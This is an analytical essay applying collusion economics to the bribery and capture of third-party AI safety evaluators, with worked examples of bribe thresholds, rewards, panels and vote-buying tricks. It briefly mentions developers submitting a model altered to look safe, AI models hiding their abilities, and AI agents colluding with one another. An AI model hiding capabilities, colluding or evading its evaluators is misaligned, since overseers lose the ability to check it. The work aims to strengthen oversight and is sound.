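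| Change | B* | Developer's highest offer | Value needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50 | – |
| V falls from 50 to 25 | 4 | 25 | V below 4 |
| t falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 8 | 50 | t below 0.04 |
| r rises from 0 to 5 | 14 | 50 | r above 23 |
| p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 8 | 50 | None: at p = 1, B* is only 40 |
| L rises from 20 to 40 | 8 | 50 | L above 250 |
| F rises from 0 to 100 | 4 | 40 | F above 460 |

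The reward r is the smallest of the sums required, because an evaluator that colludes loses it for certain, whereas the evaluator and the developer face penalties only if they are caught. But a reward of more than $23 million for a single finding would tempt evaluators in other ways.

As the row for p shows, even certain exposure would not prevent the deal, because the developer could spend $40 million to compensate the evaluator for its $20 million loss and still come out $10 million ahead. Detection therefore has to be combined with penalties. If F is $100 million, a detection probability of 36% is enough to prevent the deal, because B* rises to $14.4 million while the most the developer would offer drops to $14 million.

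A penalty can also raise the bribe a developer will offer, depending on what it punishes. *Collusion in hierarchical agency* points out that a heavier punishment for a manager raises the bribe he will offer the auditor. Suppose a regulator fines the developer $30 million whenever an evaluator reports a serious hazard. A clean report now saves the developer the fine as well, so V rises from $50 million to $80 million. A fine of the same size for concealment lowers the developer's highest offer by only $3 million, because the developer pays it one time in ten. A regulator that punishes developers for dangerous models therefore has to protect the evaluator from bribery much better than one that does not.

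Retaliation enters the formula through r. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If an honest report would cost the evaluator $3 million in future work with the developer, r is minus $3 million and B* is minus $2 million. The threshold is negative because the evaluator expects to lose more by reporting the hazard than by hiding it, so the developer needn't offer anything.

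### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that a corrupt bargain can be enforced like a legal contract. *Monitoring and Collusion*, a study of how to control auditors with rewards and punishments, makes the same assumption. In reality, a developer can refuse to pay once it has the clean report. Tirole's survey distinguishes models that assume enforcement from those that explain it through a person's word of honour, fear of revenge or concern for reputation. An evaluator that thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid will want a promise of $8 million, twice the threshold in the example, and a developer that intends to keep its word must budget for the full amount. B* is therefore too low where the parties distrust each other, but about right where repeated dealings have built trust.

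It also assumes that each side knows what the other has at stake. A developer will often know what the evaluator found, but the evaluator can only guess at V. Suppose the evaluator thinks V is equally likely to be $10 million or $50 million, and can make only one demand. Asking for just under $50 million works half the time and still earns more on average than asking for just under $10 million, which always works. The evaluator therefore asks for the larger sum, and a developer with $10 million at stake refuses, although both would have gained from a deal at $6 million.

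This ignorance helps the principal. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, work out which contracts are collusion-proof when the colluding parties do not know each other's information. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) show that under the same condition a supervisor is worth having even if its information is soft (unverifiable). That is encouraging for AI evaluation, where many findings are matters of judgement. But the principal doesn't know V either, and a reward set to withstand a $50 million stake will not prevent collusion if the true stake is $200 million.

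Attitudes to risk also matter. Laffont and Tirole assume everyone is risk-neutral, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million counts the same as a certain loss of $2 million. But if the evaluator's whole budget is $20 million, it may fear that chance as much as a certain loss of $5 million, which would raise B* to $10 million. Risk aversion also makes rewards less effective, because an evaluator earns them only when it happens to find something, and a risk-averse evaluator values such uncertain income at less than its average.

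*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) examines this conflict between deterring collusion and insuring the supervisor in Tirole's original model, where the supervisor is risk-averse. There the cost of making a side deal varies with the size of the stake, so t should not be treated as a constant. An estimate of t based on conference trips and small consulting fees could be badly wrong for a $50 million bribe.

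The formula also assumes that every evaluator would accept a large enough bribe. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) drops this assumption. Some of its auditors are honest, some are not, and the principal cannot tell which. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. Tolerating collusion saves that money, but the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent effect of punishment on the manager. The paper finds that tolerating collusion can be the better choice, and always is once the punishment is severe enough. Presumably the chance of meeting an honest auditor is then enough to deter the manager.

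In the example, if nine in ten evaluators are incorruptible, a collusion-proof design pays more than $23 million for each hazard reported, mostly to evaluators who would have reported it for nothing. A design without rewards leaves one in ten discovered hazards hidden. If the principal counts the reward as a pure cost, tolerating collusion is cheaper as long as a hidden hazard does less than about $230 million of damage on average. Tolerating it may be reasonable for a model that gives poor tax advice, but is hard to defend for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

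In the formula, the evaluator sells its silence after finding a hazard, but a developer could also pay beforehand for a careless inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such deals to Tirole's model. To show their effect in the example, we first raise r to $24 million, which lifts B* to $52 million and makes the design collusion-proof. Now suppose the developer makes its offer before testing starts, when both sides put the chance of finding a hazard at one in five, and a proper inspection costs the evaluator $1 million.

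By not looking, the evaluator gives up a one-in-five chance of $26 million (the reward plus the $2 million expected loss), which is worth $5.2 million, but saves the $1 million cost of inspection. It therefore needs $4.2 million of benefit, which costs the developer $8.4 million. The developer has a one-in-five chance of needing a $50 million favour, so the deal is worth $10 million to it and goes ahead. This calculation makes the design look stronger than it is, because it assumes that an evaluator loses as much for failing to look as for hiding what it saw. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore these early deals when inspection is likely to produce information at low cost. In this example, inspection would have to cost less than $200,000. Frontier AI evaluation takes skilled people weeks or months, and they often find nothing conclusive, so early deals are a real concern.

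### Has anyone applied this to AI?

Nobody appears to have applied Laffont and Tirole's model to AI evaluation, though several papers cover related problems. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which private regulators oversee AI companies, and examines how government incentives could keep them vigilant. It warns that a company racing to be first might offer its regulator more than any government would, but it leaves collusion to later work. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies familiar remedies such as rotation, mainly to stop AI agents from colluding with one another.

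*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) comes closer to giving a price. It proposes that a committee of auditors vote on the safety of each "skill", an add-on package that gives an AI agent new abilities. Auditors on the losing side forfeit part of a deposit. In a simulation with fifteen honest and five malicious auditors, the honest auditors' holdings nearly doubled over 600 rounds, while the malicious ones lost most of their reputation. In the terms used here, the deposit is L, and p is close to 1 because the other votes expose a false vote. But the analysis assumes that the other nineteen auditors vote truthfully. A developer with $50 million at stake might try to bribe enough of them to change the result.

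The nearest application is *Multi-Stakeholder Agile Governance Mechanism of AI Based on Credit Entropy* (2025), in which AI firms can bribe the outside auditors who license them. Firms, auditors and government gradually shift towards whatever strategy has worked best for them. The paper finds that in a mature market, firms and auditors can settle into stable collusion even when the government actively supervises them.

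However, the bribe is fixed in advance at 85 units. In the scenario meant to represent such a market, a colluding firm earns 75 after paying the bribe and its penalty, while a compliant firm earns 60. The colluding firm could therefore raise its bribe to almost 100 and still earn more than it would by complying. With the bribe at 85, a fine of just over 185 on the auditor is enough to make honest work pay better, but if the firm can raise its offer, the fine has to reach about 200.

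## Should evaluators be paid more, or paid for what they find?

In the running example, a developer can buy silence for $4 million when the report is worth $50 million to it. A principal that wants to close this gap with money has three options. It can pay the evaluator a generous fee and stop paying if it catches the evaluator hiding something. It can pay a reward for each hazard the evaluator reports. Or it can withhold payment until someone has checked the report, and pay only if it was accurate. Each option makes silence more expensive, but they differ in how much the principal must promise and in what else they give the evaluator an incentive to do.

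### A job worth keeping

Economists call the first scheme an efficiency wage. The employer pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere, so the worker has more to lose by being fired. Its use against bribery goes back to a 1974 article by Gary Becker and George Stigler on the pay of law enforcers. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, note that Becker and Stigler also considered requiring enforcers to post a bond, a deposit they forfeit for misconduct.

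In the formula for the capture threshold, a wage premium adds to L, the evaluator's loss on detection. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, adding $10 million to the premium raises B* by only $2 million. A $5 million reward raises B* from $4 million to $14 million, because a captured evaluator gives up the reward whether or not it is detected. The table shows how large a premium or a reward must be, in millions of dollars, to withstand the full $50 million stake.

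| Chance that suppression comes to light | Wage premium needed | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 23 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 7 |

The $230 million can be spread over many evaluations. An evaluator that expects to earn an extra $23 million a year for ten years has $230 million to lose at the start. If it evaluates ten models a year, that premium is $2.3 million per evaluation. A $23 million reward for finding a hazard costs about $4.6 million per evaluation if one evaluation in five finds one. So a high wage can cost less than a reward if the evaluator has plenty of steady work.

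Few AI evaluators have steady work of that kind, since their contracts last only weeks or months. The protection also weakens as the end of the work approaches. In the tenth year, the evaluator has only $23 million of premium left to lose, and B* falls to $8.6 million. A bond would solve this problem, but a non-profit evaluator can hardly deposit $230 million.

A high wage also gives the evaluator little reason to look hard, since an evaluator that finds nothing has nothing to conceal. Suppose again that a proper inspection costs the evaluator $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a hazard. A reward of more than $5 million for finding one makes the inspection worthwhile. A wage does so only if the principal also withdraws it when the evaluator misses a hazard. The evaluator must then stand to lose more than $50 million, because there is only a one-in-fifty chance that a missed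 hazard exists and comes to light. This rule would also ruin some evaluators that looked carefully but were unlucky.

Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study this problem of effort with an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. They find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution if the hope of a bribe was part of what made the inspector look for violations. They still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate it. But a principal that eliminates bribery has to give the inspector another reason to work.

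### What a small reward does

The design still fails with a reward of $5 million. The developer pays $14 million for silence instead of $4 million, and the public learns no more than before. The reward prevents only deals worth between $4 million and $14 million to the developer.

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, found both effects in a field experiment in Pakistan's Punjab province. A formula determines property tax there, but inspectors have discretion over the facts that go into it. For example, the tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on an owner-occupied one, and an inspector can take a bribe to record a rented home as owner-occupied. The experiment covered all 482 of the province's urban tax districts. In 218 of them, chosen at random, the three-person tax team received a bonus for two years, averaging 30% of what it collected above a benchmark based on past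 revenue. Many of the staff at least doubled their salaries.

By the end, the districts with bonuses were collecting about 10% more than the others, and their revenue had grown 46% faster. Nearly all the extra money came from a small number of valuable properties whose tax the inspectors had corrected. Their owners paid much more tax and did not report higher bribes. Most other owners paid the same tax as before, but said the going bribe for a property like theirs had risen by about a third, or roughly $6.

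This is consistent with the capture threshold. Once an inspector earns a bonus for an honest assessment, an owner who wants a false one has to compensate him for losing it. Some owners find the new price too high and pay their tax, while the rest pay the larger bribe. The bribe figures are less certain than the revenue figures because they come from a survey about the going rate, not from observed payments. But the pattern is worrying for AI evaluation. Partial success was still useful to the government of Punjab because every corrected property brought in money, whereas a regulator that deters bribery over minor hazards but not over the most valuable models leaves the worst risks in place.

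### False alarms and extortion

A reward large enough to withstand the developer's best offer also creates an incentive to invent hazards. An evaluator that earns $24 million for reporting a hazard may report one that doesn't exist, or threaten to do so unless the developer pays. Polinsky and Shavell call these acts framing and extortion. They show that both weaken deterrence, which depends on how much more people expect to pay if they break the law than if they obey it.

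In one of their numerical examples, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and the authorities detect 11% of offenders. Without corruption, people commit the offence only if they gain more than $1,100 from it. With corruption, offenders who are caught pay a $7,000 bribe instead of the fine, and innocent people have a 3.3% chance of having to pay the same amount to an officer who could frame them. People then commit the offence if they gain more than $539.

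The same calculation gives a worse result for AI. Suppose the evaluator has examined a harmless model, and the reward goes to anyone who judges a model to be a serious risk. A false alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, which would lose the evaluator the reward and $20 million of future work. Raising one is therefore worth $19.6 million to the evaluator on average. The evaluator will agree not to raise it for a payment that costs the developer at least $39.2 million, and the developer will pay because the alarm would cost it $50 million. A developer with a dangerous model loses $50 million, since the evaluator is now too expensive to bribe. Making the model safe therefore saves the developer less than $11 million.

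Punishing extortion may not help. Polinsky and Shavell find, to their own surprise, that the state should punish bribery and framing as heavily as it can but not punish extortion. A penalty for extortion either fails to stop it and adds to what innocent people pay, or leads officers to frame people instead of threatening them. As a compromise, they propose setting the reward high enough to discourage some bribery but not so high that framing becomes common.

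The danger of extortion depends on the kind of evidence. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) explains that a supervisor cannot make a credible threat with hard evidence, which can be hidden but not forged. A police officer can ignore a blood sample that proves a driver was drunk, but cannot create one. If the sample clears the driver, the officer could threaten to lose it, but would earn nothing by losing it.

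Their own model differs only in that the supervisor can forge evidence with the agent's help, but not alone. The officer and the driver, for example, can easily substitute a clean sample together. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor something for admitting that the evidence is inconclusive. That payment makes extortion possible, because a supervisor who holds proof of good conduct can threaten to hide it and collect the payment for an inconclusive report.

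A developer and an evaluator could forge evidence together in much the same way. The developer could supply a version of the model altered to behave safely, and the evaluator could certify it as the one on sale. If a regulator responded by paying well for inconclusive reports, an evaluator with favorable evidence could threaten to withhold it. The threat would be credible because evaluations of frontier models are often inconclusive, so another inconclusive report would not seem unusual.

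Khalil and colleagues conclude that the principal should always prevent extortion, but may do better to allow some bribery when the evidence is soft. A bribe acts as a kind of penalty because the people who pay it have misbehaved, whereas extortion falls on people who did as they should. This conclusion is hard to carry over to AI because their principal is an employer who wants effort from a worker as cheaply as possible, and who doesn't have to account for the harm a dangerous model could do to outsiders after a successful bribe.

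A right of appeal can also limit extortion. In Mishra and Mookherjee's model in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, an inspector can exaggerate an offence only up to the point where the accused would rather appeal than pay. If the accused recovers the cost of a successful appeal, the largest possible exaggeration is that cost times the odds against success. An evaluator could therefore extort at most $500,000 from a developer whose appeal would cost $2 million and have an 80% chance of success, but up to $8 million if the chance were 20%. Mishra and Mookherjee suggest lowering the official fine by the same amount, so that the fine and the extortion together equal the penalty the law intended. This works for fines, which a regulator can set at any level, but is less useful when the penalty is a ban on releasing the model.

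Appeals work when somebody can establish the facts. A rerun can settle whether a model really broke into a network, so a reward for reproducible break-ins should produce few false alarms. With the $24 million reward, a false alarm stops being profitable once the chance of exposure passes about 55%, and a rerun should expose false alarms much more often than that. For a judgement such as "the company's safety culture is poor", an appeal would mostly set one opinion against another. Rewarding only findings that someone else can reproduce would avoid this problem, but evaluators would then concentrate on hazards that leave logs and neglect others, such as weak management or a model that may be hiding its abilities.

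### Keeping the developer guessing

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows exactly what the evaluator stands to lose and can offer a bribe just large enough to cover it. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose that the principal remove this knowledge by paying monitors different wages, chosen at random. Each monitor knows its own wage, but the firm it inspects does not. A monitor loses its wage if the principal catches it in a false report.

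Suppose a firm gains 10 by breaking the rules. If the monitor refuses its bribe and reports it, the firm ends up 10 worse off than if it had obeyed. A false report has a 50% chance of being discovered, and the monitor receives the full bribe. If every monitor earns the same premium w, each will accept any bribe above 0.5w. The principal must raise this threshold to 10 so that the bribe uses up the firm's entire gain, which requires a premium of 20.

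Now let the premium vary, and let F(w) be the share of monitors who earn w or less. A firm that offers a bribe of b wins over the monitors whose premium is below 2b. It keeps 10 − b if the monitor accepts and loses 10 if the monitor refuses. Breaking the rules doesn't pay if

F(2b) × (10 − b) ≤ (1 − F(2b)) × 10,

which simplifies to F(2b) ≤ 10/(20 − b). The cheapest distribution meets this limit exactly at every possible bribe, so

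F(w) = 10/(20 − 0.5w), for w between 0 and 20.

Half of the monitors receive no premium, since F(0) is one half. A firm that offers a token bribe gains 10 with that half and loses 10 with the others, so it breaks even on average. A bribe of 5 works on two-thirds of the monitors. The firm then keeps 5 two times in three and loses 10 one time in three, so it again breaks even. A bribe of 10 always works but leaves the firm with nothing. The average premium is 20 × (1 − ln 2), or about 6.1, less than a third of the fixed premium. A cruder version pays half of the monitors nothing and the other half 20, for an average of 10, which is half the fixed premium.

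Randomizing the premium also saves money in the running example. Suppose a developer gains $25 million by cutting corners on safety and would lose $50 million from an honest report. To make cutting corners unprofitable, a fixed premium has to be $105 million, on top of the $20 million the evaluator already stands to lose. Random premiums averaging about $29 million have the same effect. However, they only deter developers from deliberately cutting corners. Many AI hazards appear without anyone choosing them, and a developer that discovers one can still avoid a $50 million loss by hiding it.

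Random pay can also backfire. Ortner and Chassang show this by adding a private reluctance to take bribes, such as a bad conscience, which varies between monitors. If strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance, equal wages are best, because moving a dollar from one monitor to another makes the first easier to corrupt by more than it makes the second harder to corrupt. Random pay is better when weak reluctance is more common. A regulator usually won't know which is more common among the evaluators it hires.

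The scheme also depends on secrecy. Ortner and Chassang are not very worried that monitors will reveal how much they have to lose, because those with little to lose gain by pretending to have a lot. But AI evaluators are under pressure to publish who funds them and on what terms, and if a few developers dealt repeatedly with the same few evaluators, they would learn a lot about the evaluators' finances. Varying the scrutiny instead of the pay avoids some of these difficulties. The principal could secretly plan to re-examine some reports closely and others hardly at all, which has the same effect on corrupt evaluators without hurting honest ones. Ortner and Chassang cite a real example, Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. Contractors who know that some inspectors are police officers can no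 longer count on bribing an inspector cheaply.

Ortner and Chassang also caution against judging any pay scheme by the number of offences that monitors report, because a rise in reports may mean either that monitors have become more honest or that firms are behaving worse. They find a way to tell whether a small change in pay would help, by comparing how often monitors on different wages report offences. But this requires data from many pairs of monitors and firms, and there are only a few frontier AI developers.

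### Bounties and payments that can be taken back

*Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, compares two ways for a government to pay AI auditors. The first is a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The second, which they call a vigilant incentive, is a payment that every auditor receives but must give back if it fails to catch an unsafe company. They study whether auditors will invest in good tools and do not consider bribery.

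The model has fifty auditors and fifty AI companies, and the companies are racing to bring a new ability to market. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and pays an extra cost of 1 for its tools and staff. A poor auditor doesn't pay this cost and catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is good. Auditors and companies tend to copy peers who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

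The market fails with a bounty of 1.2. Once an auditor invests in better tools, the companies it inspects become safe, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a poor auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. With a vigilant payment of 1.2, a good auditor inspecting safe companies keeps the payment and earns 0.2, while a poor auditor has to return it and earns nothing. Many auditors now invest, but some become complacent once companies behave well. Combining the two payments works less well than the vigilant payment alone.

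The argument that the bounty fails assumes that companies can see how good an auditor is and can make themselves safe at will. Both assumptions are reasonable for conduct such as skipping a required test, but less so for a dangerous ability that emerges in training and that the company may not have noticed. A bounty hunter would still find such hazards, however careful the companies were.

The vigilant payment relies on the government always discovering what a poor auditor missed. That matters a great deal once bribery is possible, because a payment the evaluator may have to return also adds to L. If discovery is certain, a payment of just over $5 million makes the running example collusion-proof. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the payment has to exceed $230 million, as any other wage premium would. The vigilant payment also penalises honest failure. Even the good auditors in the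 model miss 40% of unsafe companies, and the 2023 preprint of *Both eyes open* concedes that private bodies may not want to join a scheme in which they could lose the business by missing a hazard.

According to the preprint, bounties can also arise unintentionally. If evaluators gain a reputation, and so more work, by exposing unsafe companies, they have a reason to exaggerate even on a flat fee. An AI evaluator gets press coverage and perhaps donations for uncovering an alarming ability, but not for finding nothing.

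### Does pay for accuracy satisfy the ban?

Paying evaluators for each hazard they find conflicts with the ban on findings-based pay in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. The ban is mainly meant to stop developers from paying for favourable findings. But a regulator's reward for finding hazards also gives the evaluator a financial interest in the result, and a developer could reasonably complain of bias. A flat fee complies with the ban and, in the running example, leaves the threshold at $4 million.

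Paying for accuracy looks like a solution, because the evaluator earns the same for a correct warning as for a correct all-clear. A strict reading of the Forum's wording forbids this too, since the payment still depends on how the findings compare with a later check. But it respects the purpose of the rule, as long as someone other than the developer pays and chooses the checker. The signatories could allow it by banning only payments that depend on whether a finding is favorable.

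Whether paying for findings works depends on the checker. Suppose the evaluator receives $10 million if a later check agrees with its report, and the check has a one-in-ten chance of finding a hidden hazard. If the evaluator hands over its logs of the break-ins, the checker can rerun them and confirm an honest warning, so honesty earns the full $10 million. Hiding the logs earns $9 million on average, because nine times in ten the checker finds nothing and agrees with the false all-clear. B* rises from $4 million to $6 million, a small improvement.

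If the warning rests on judgement, the checker has to form its own view and will miss the hazard nine times in ten. An honest evaluator then earns $1 million on average, while a dishonest one still earns $9 million. B* drops to minus $12 million, so the developer gets a favourable report without paying anything. The payment helps only if the checker recognises more than half of such hazards. If it recognises 90% of them, B* rises to $52 million and the design works.

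The experiment in Punjab included a modest test of this kind of pay. In one group of districts, Khan and colleagues raised or lowered the revenue bonus by up to three-quarters of a basic salary, depending on the district's rank in an independent survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. Assessments there were not noticeably more accurate than under the plain revenue bonus, and the gain in revenue was about half as large. The adjustment depended on the whole district's rank and combined accuracy with satisfaction, so an inspector had little to gain from assessing any particular house accurately. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also paid for accuracy, though alongside several other reforms.

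Checking was easy in Punjab, where a surveyor could measure a building and apply the formula. An AI evaluator's estimate that a model has, say, a 3% chance of breaking into a given network is harder to check, because a single break-in would not prove it wrong. A regulator could pay evaluators for accuracy on findings that a second team can reproduce, and pay a flat fee for the rest. That would fulfil the purpose of the Forum's rule, but where the flat fee applied, buying a favourable judgement from the evaluator would cost no more than before.

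## Do several evaluators cost more to corrupt than one?

A regulator that cannot afford a large enough reward for one evaluator might hire three. Suppose three evaluators have each found that the model in the running example can break into company networks, and each would keep quiet for $4 million. If any one of them can block approval, the developer has to bribe them all, and B* is $12 million. If approval takes two favourable reports, the developer has to bribe two evaluators, and B* is $8 million. If approval takes only one, B* is still $4 million, and the developer can approach whichever evaluator is cheapest.

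Even $12 million is far below the $50 million that approval is worth. Raising the cost of corruption above that would take thirteen evaluators, each able to block approval. Combining the power to block with rewards for reporting the hazard works better. Three evaluators with that power would refuse bribes if each earned a little over $6.3 million for a report. The rewards would total $19 million, compared with $23 million for a single evaluator, and the smaller individual reward would give each evaluator less reason to invent a hazard.

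The price rises faster than the number of evaluators if they can expose one another. The $12 million figure is based on each evaluator facing the same 10% risk however many others take part in the deal. But suppose each silenced evaluator has a separate 10% chance of leaking the secret, and one leak exposes them all. The risk to each is then 27% with three evaluators and 34% with four, which raises the total price to about $33 million and $55 million respectively. Four evaluators would therefore be enough. Adding evaluators increases only the risk of a leak, because a serious accident would expose the hazard however many evaluators had hidden it.

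Having several evaluators also offers little protection unless they examine the same thing. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, but Apollo, METR and Transluce are studying different questions, so when one of them finds something, the others may not have seen it.

### Buying a committee for pennies

Adding evaluators can even make corruption cheaper. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines a builder who wants to buy a green from the three neighbours who own it, at a price so low that each would lose $10,000. The sale needs two of their three votes. The builder promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote decides the outcome.

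Each neighbour then reasons as follows. If the other two agree with each other, my vote changes nothing, so I may as well take the penny. If they disagree, my vote decides it, but the builder will cover my whole loss and I still get the penny. All three vote yes. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote was decisive, so the builder owes no compensation and gets the green for three cents. Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can sign binding contracts with one another.

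This scheme works for a committee of any size and under any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is decisive, so the builder has to pay every member in full.

*Bribing Voters*, a 2007 political science paper, also covers voters who lose something by how they vote, whatever the outcome. A legislator who votes for an unpopular bill may lose the next election even if the bill fails. Suppose this personal loss is k and the loss from a bad outcome is c. A briber who needs two votes out of three can fully compensate two voters, which costs 2(c + k). Or the briber can pay all three voters k and promise to add c for anyone whose vote is decisive. If all three accept, no single vote is decisive, so the briber pays only 3k. The briber chooses whichever is cheaper.

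For an AI evaluator, k is r + pL, the reward it gives up plus its expected loss from someone discovering what it hid. In the running example, k is $2 million and c is zero. Buying two evaluators is then the cheaper method, and it costs the $8 million given above because half of each dollar reaches them.

Suppose each evaluator also cares about the public, and would give up $10 million to keep a dangerous model off the market. Bribing a single evaluator costs $24 million. Bribing three who decide by majority costs only $12 million, half as much, because the developer needs to compensate them only for the $2 million of personal risk. If any one of the three could block approval, bribing them would cost $72 million, which would be enough to deter the developer.

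The cheap method therefore works less well the more evaluators are held accountable for their own reports. If they care only about the outcome, corrupting a majority of them costs almost nothing. A regulator can prevent this by attaching rewards and penalties to each evaluator's report, or by giving each evaluator the power to block approval.

It could also hide the individual reports from the developer, so the developer couldn't tell which one was decisive. With the conscientious evaluators, this raises the price under majority rule from $12 million to at least $48 million. Dal Bó recommends secrecy where members care mainly about the outcome, as voters in a general election do, and openness where members answer to well-informed people for how they voted. Secrecy is hard to achieve in AI evaluation because the developer often knows what each evaluator found.

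The method also requires each evaluator to trust the developer's promise about decisive votes, which is complicated to offer in secret. But *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses a cruder attempt by the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, judging by a witness's testimony, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believes the verdict is settled has less reason to refuse the money.

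In the formal model in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, bribing more members than necessary also lowers the bribe each one accepts, because each is less likely to cast the deciding vote.

### How large should a panel be?

Name-Correa and Yildirim's *A Capture Theory of Committees* (2016) works out how many experts a principal should appoint when the only reason to add more is to make bribery expensive. All the experts must approve, which rules out the builder's trick. An applicant gains v if its project is approved. The project's value to society, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between −S and S. Each expert learns s and approves if s + αb is positive, where b is the bribe and α measures how easily money sways that expert. The applicant knows neither s nor α.

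Since everyone must agree, the applicant has to win over the least corruptible of the n experts. Call that expert's average corruptibility μₙ. If the applicant offers each expert b, payable on approval, its expected gain is

(S + μₙb)/(2S) × (v − nb).

The first factor is the chance of approval and the second is what the applicant keeps. Starting from no bribe, a small increase in b is worth μₙv/(2S) in extra chances of approval and costs n/2 on average. Bribery therefore doesn't pay if

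μₙ/n ≤ S/v.

A larger panel helps because the applicant has to pay more people and because its least corruptible member is likely to be harder to corrupt than that of a smaller panel. Suppose average corruptibility is 25 and v equals S. If all experts are equally corruptible, the panel needs 25 members. If corruptibility instead follows an exponential distribution, and so varies widely, a panel of five is enough, because the least corruptible of five experts has an average corruptibility of only 5.

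These numbers apply when the experts learn the truth for free. If each has to pay to investigate, only one does so, and the others approve the project and leave the decision to that one. The idle members still serve as decoys, because the applicant can't tell which member investigated and must bribe them all. But their stubbornness no longer matters, so the panel again needs 25 members. An AI developer, however, could easily tell which evaluator had investigated, because it can see who has run tests on its systems.

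Threats make matters worse because an applicant has to pay a promised bribe when the project goes through, but has to carry out a threat only when the project fails. If the applicant can threaten harm worth as much as v, the panel needs eight members instead of five. AI developers can easily carry out such threats by withdrawing access, and a developer known to do so can intimidate several evaluators at once.

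### Setting evaluators against each other

A regulator can make a second evaluator more useful by comparing the two reports. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) proposes rewarding an auditor who exposes another's lie and punishing the liar. If the reports agree, nobody receives a reward or a penalty.

In the running example, the developer can spend at most $25 million on each of two evaluators, which gives each a benefit of $12.5 million. Suppose an evaluator earns $11 million for exposing the other's silence, and the exposed evaluator is certain to lose the full $20 million. The table shows each evaluator's gain in millions of dollars, with the first evaluator's gain listed first.

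| | Second evaluator reports | Second evaluator hides |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator reports | 0, 0 | 11, −7.5 |
| First evaluator hides | −7.5, 11 | 10.5, 10.5 |

If both hide the hazard, each gains $10.5 million, after allowing for the usual one-in-ten risk of discovery. But each would do slightly better by reporting, whatever the other does. The developer can't change this by dividing the money unequally, because paying one evaluator more leaves less for the other. A single evaluator needs a reward of more than $23 million to stay honest. With two, the reward is less than half as large, and if both are honest the regulator never pays it, so its only extra expense is the second evaluation.

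Comparing reports also makes the decision rule less important. Suppose there are three evaluators and no rewards, and a developer needs two favourable reports. It could buy two for $8 million only if the third evaluator's warning did not expose them. If the warning did expose them, each bribed evaluator would be certain to lose $20 million, and the two would cost $80 million. The developer would do better to buy all three for $12 million, and the same is true if it needs only one favourable report.

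Kofman and Lawarrée assume that auditors never miss anything, which weakens the scheme. If two honest AI evaluators each independently find a real hazard 70% of the time, their reports on a dangerous model will differ 42% of the time. Punishing the one that found nothing would often punish an honest evaluator for bad luck. The regulator therefore needs evidence of concealment, such as logs of successful break-ins that an evaluator left out of its report.

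The two evaluators also must not coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely if the same auditors meet repeatedly, and that the principal has to stop them from communicating. They think this is reasonable when the principal can choose from a large pool of auditors. Frontier AI has only a few evaluators, who work for the same few developers and often know one another.

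Since a second audit is expensive, Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could order one after only some clean first reports. The simplest version fails no matter how heavy the penalty is, because if all auditors expect one another to take bribes, none of them expects to be exposed. Telling the auditors who is first doesn't help either. The second auditor then knows that the first lied, and demands a bribe as large as the reward for exposing the lie. The developer can afford this because the first auditor no longer faces any risk and will accept almost nothing.

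Their solution is to tell the second auditor that it is second only some of the time. An auditor who knows this demands more than the developer can profitably offer, and the developer can't tell whether it knows, so the first auditor runs a real risk of exposure. In the running example, suppose a second evaluation follows half of all clean reports, and the second evaluator is told half of the time that it is second. Leaving aside other ways of being caught, a reward of $21 million then works if the penalty is more than $54 million. Few AI evaluators could pay that much, so saving on second evaluations would require another punishment, such as losing a licence or going to prison.

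A regulator can also divide the work among evaluators instead of having each one repeat it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can reduce their discretion and make collusion easier to prevent.

Suppose hiding the break-ins is worth $50 million to the developer if nothing else would restrict the release, but only $10 million if a second evaluator has found a different hazard that will restrict it anyway. An evaluator that did all the work would know which case applied and could demand up to $50 million in the first case. An evaluator that saw only its own half of the work wouldn't know, so it could be sure of a deal only if it asked for $10 million or less, which would be worth at most $5 million to the evaluator. A reward of just over $3 million would then keep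 it honest.

The result depends on regulators making safe offers of this kind, which the firm will accept whatever its situation. An evaluator willing to gamble might ask for almost $50 million and hope that the other had found nothing. If the developer makes the offer instead, it can go above $10 million because it knows its own stake. Dividing the work also means that only one evaluator sees each finding, so the regulator can no longer compare reports.

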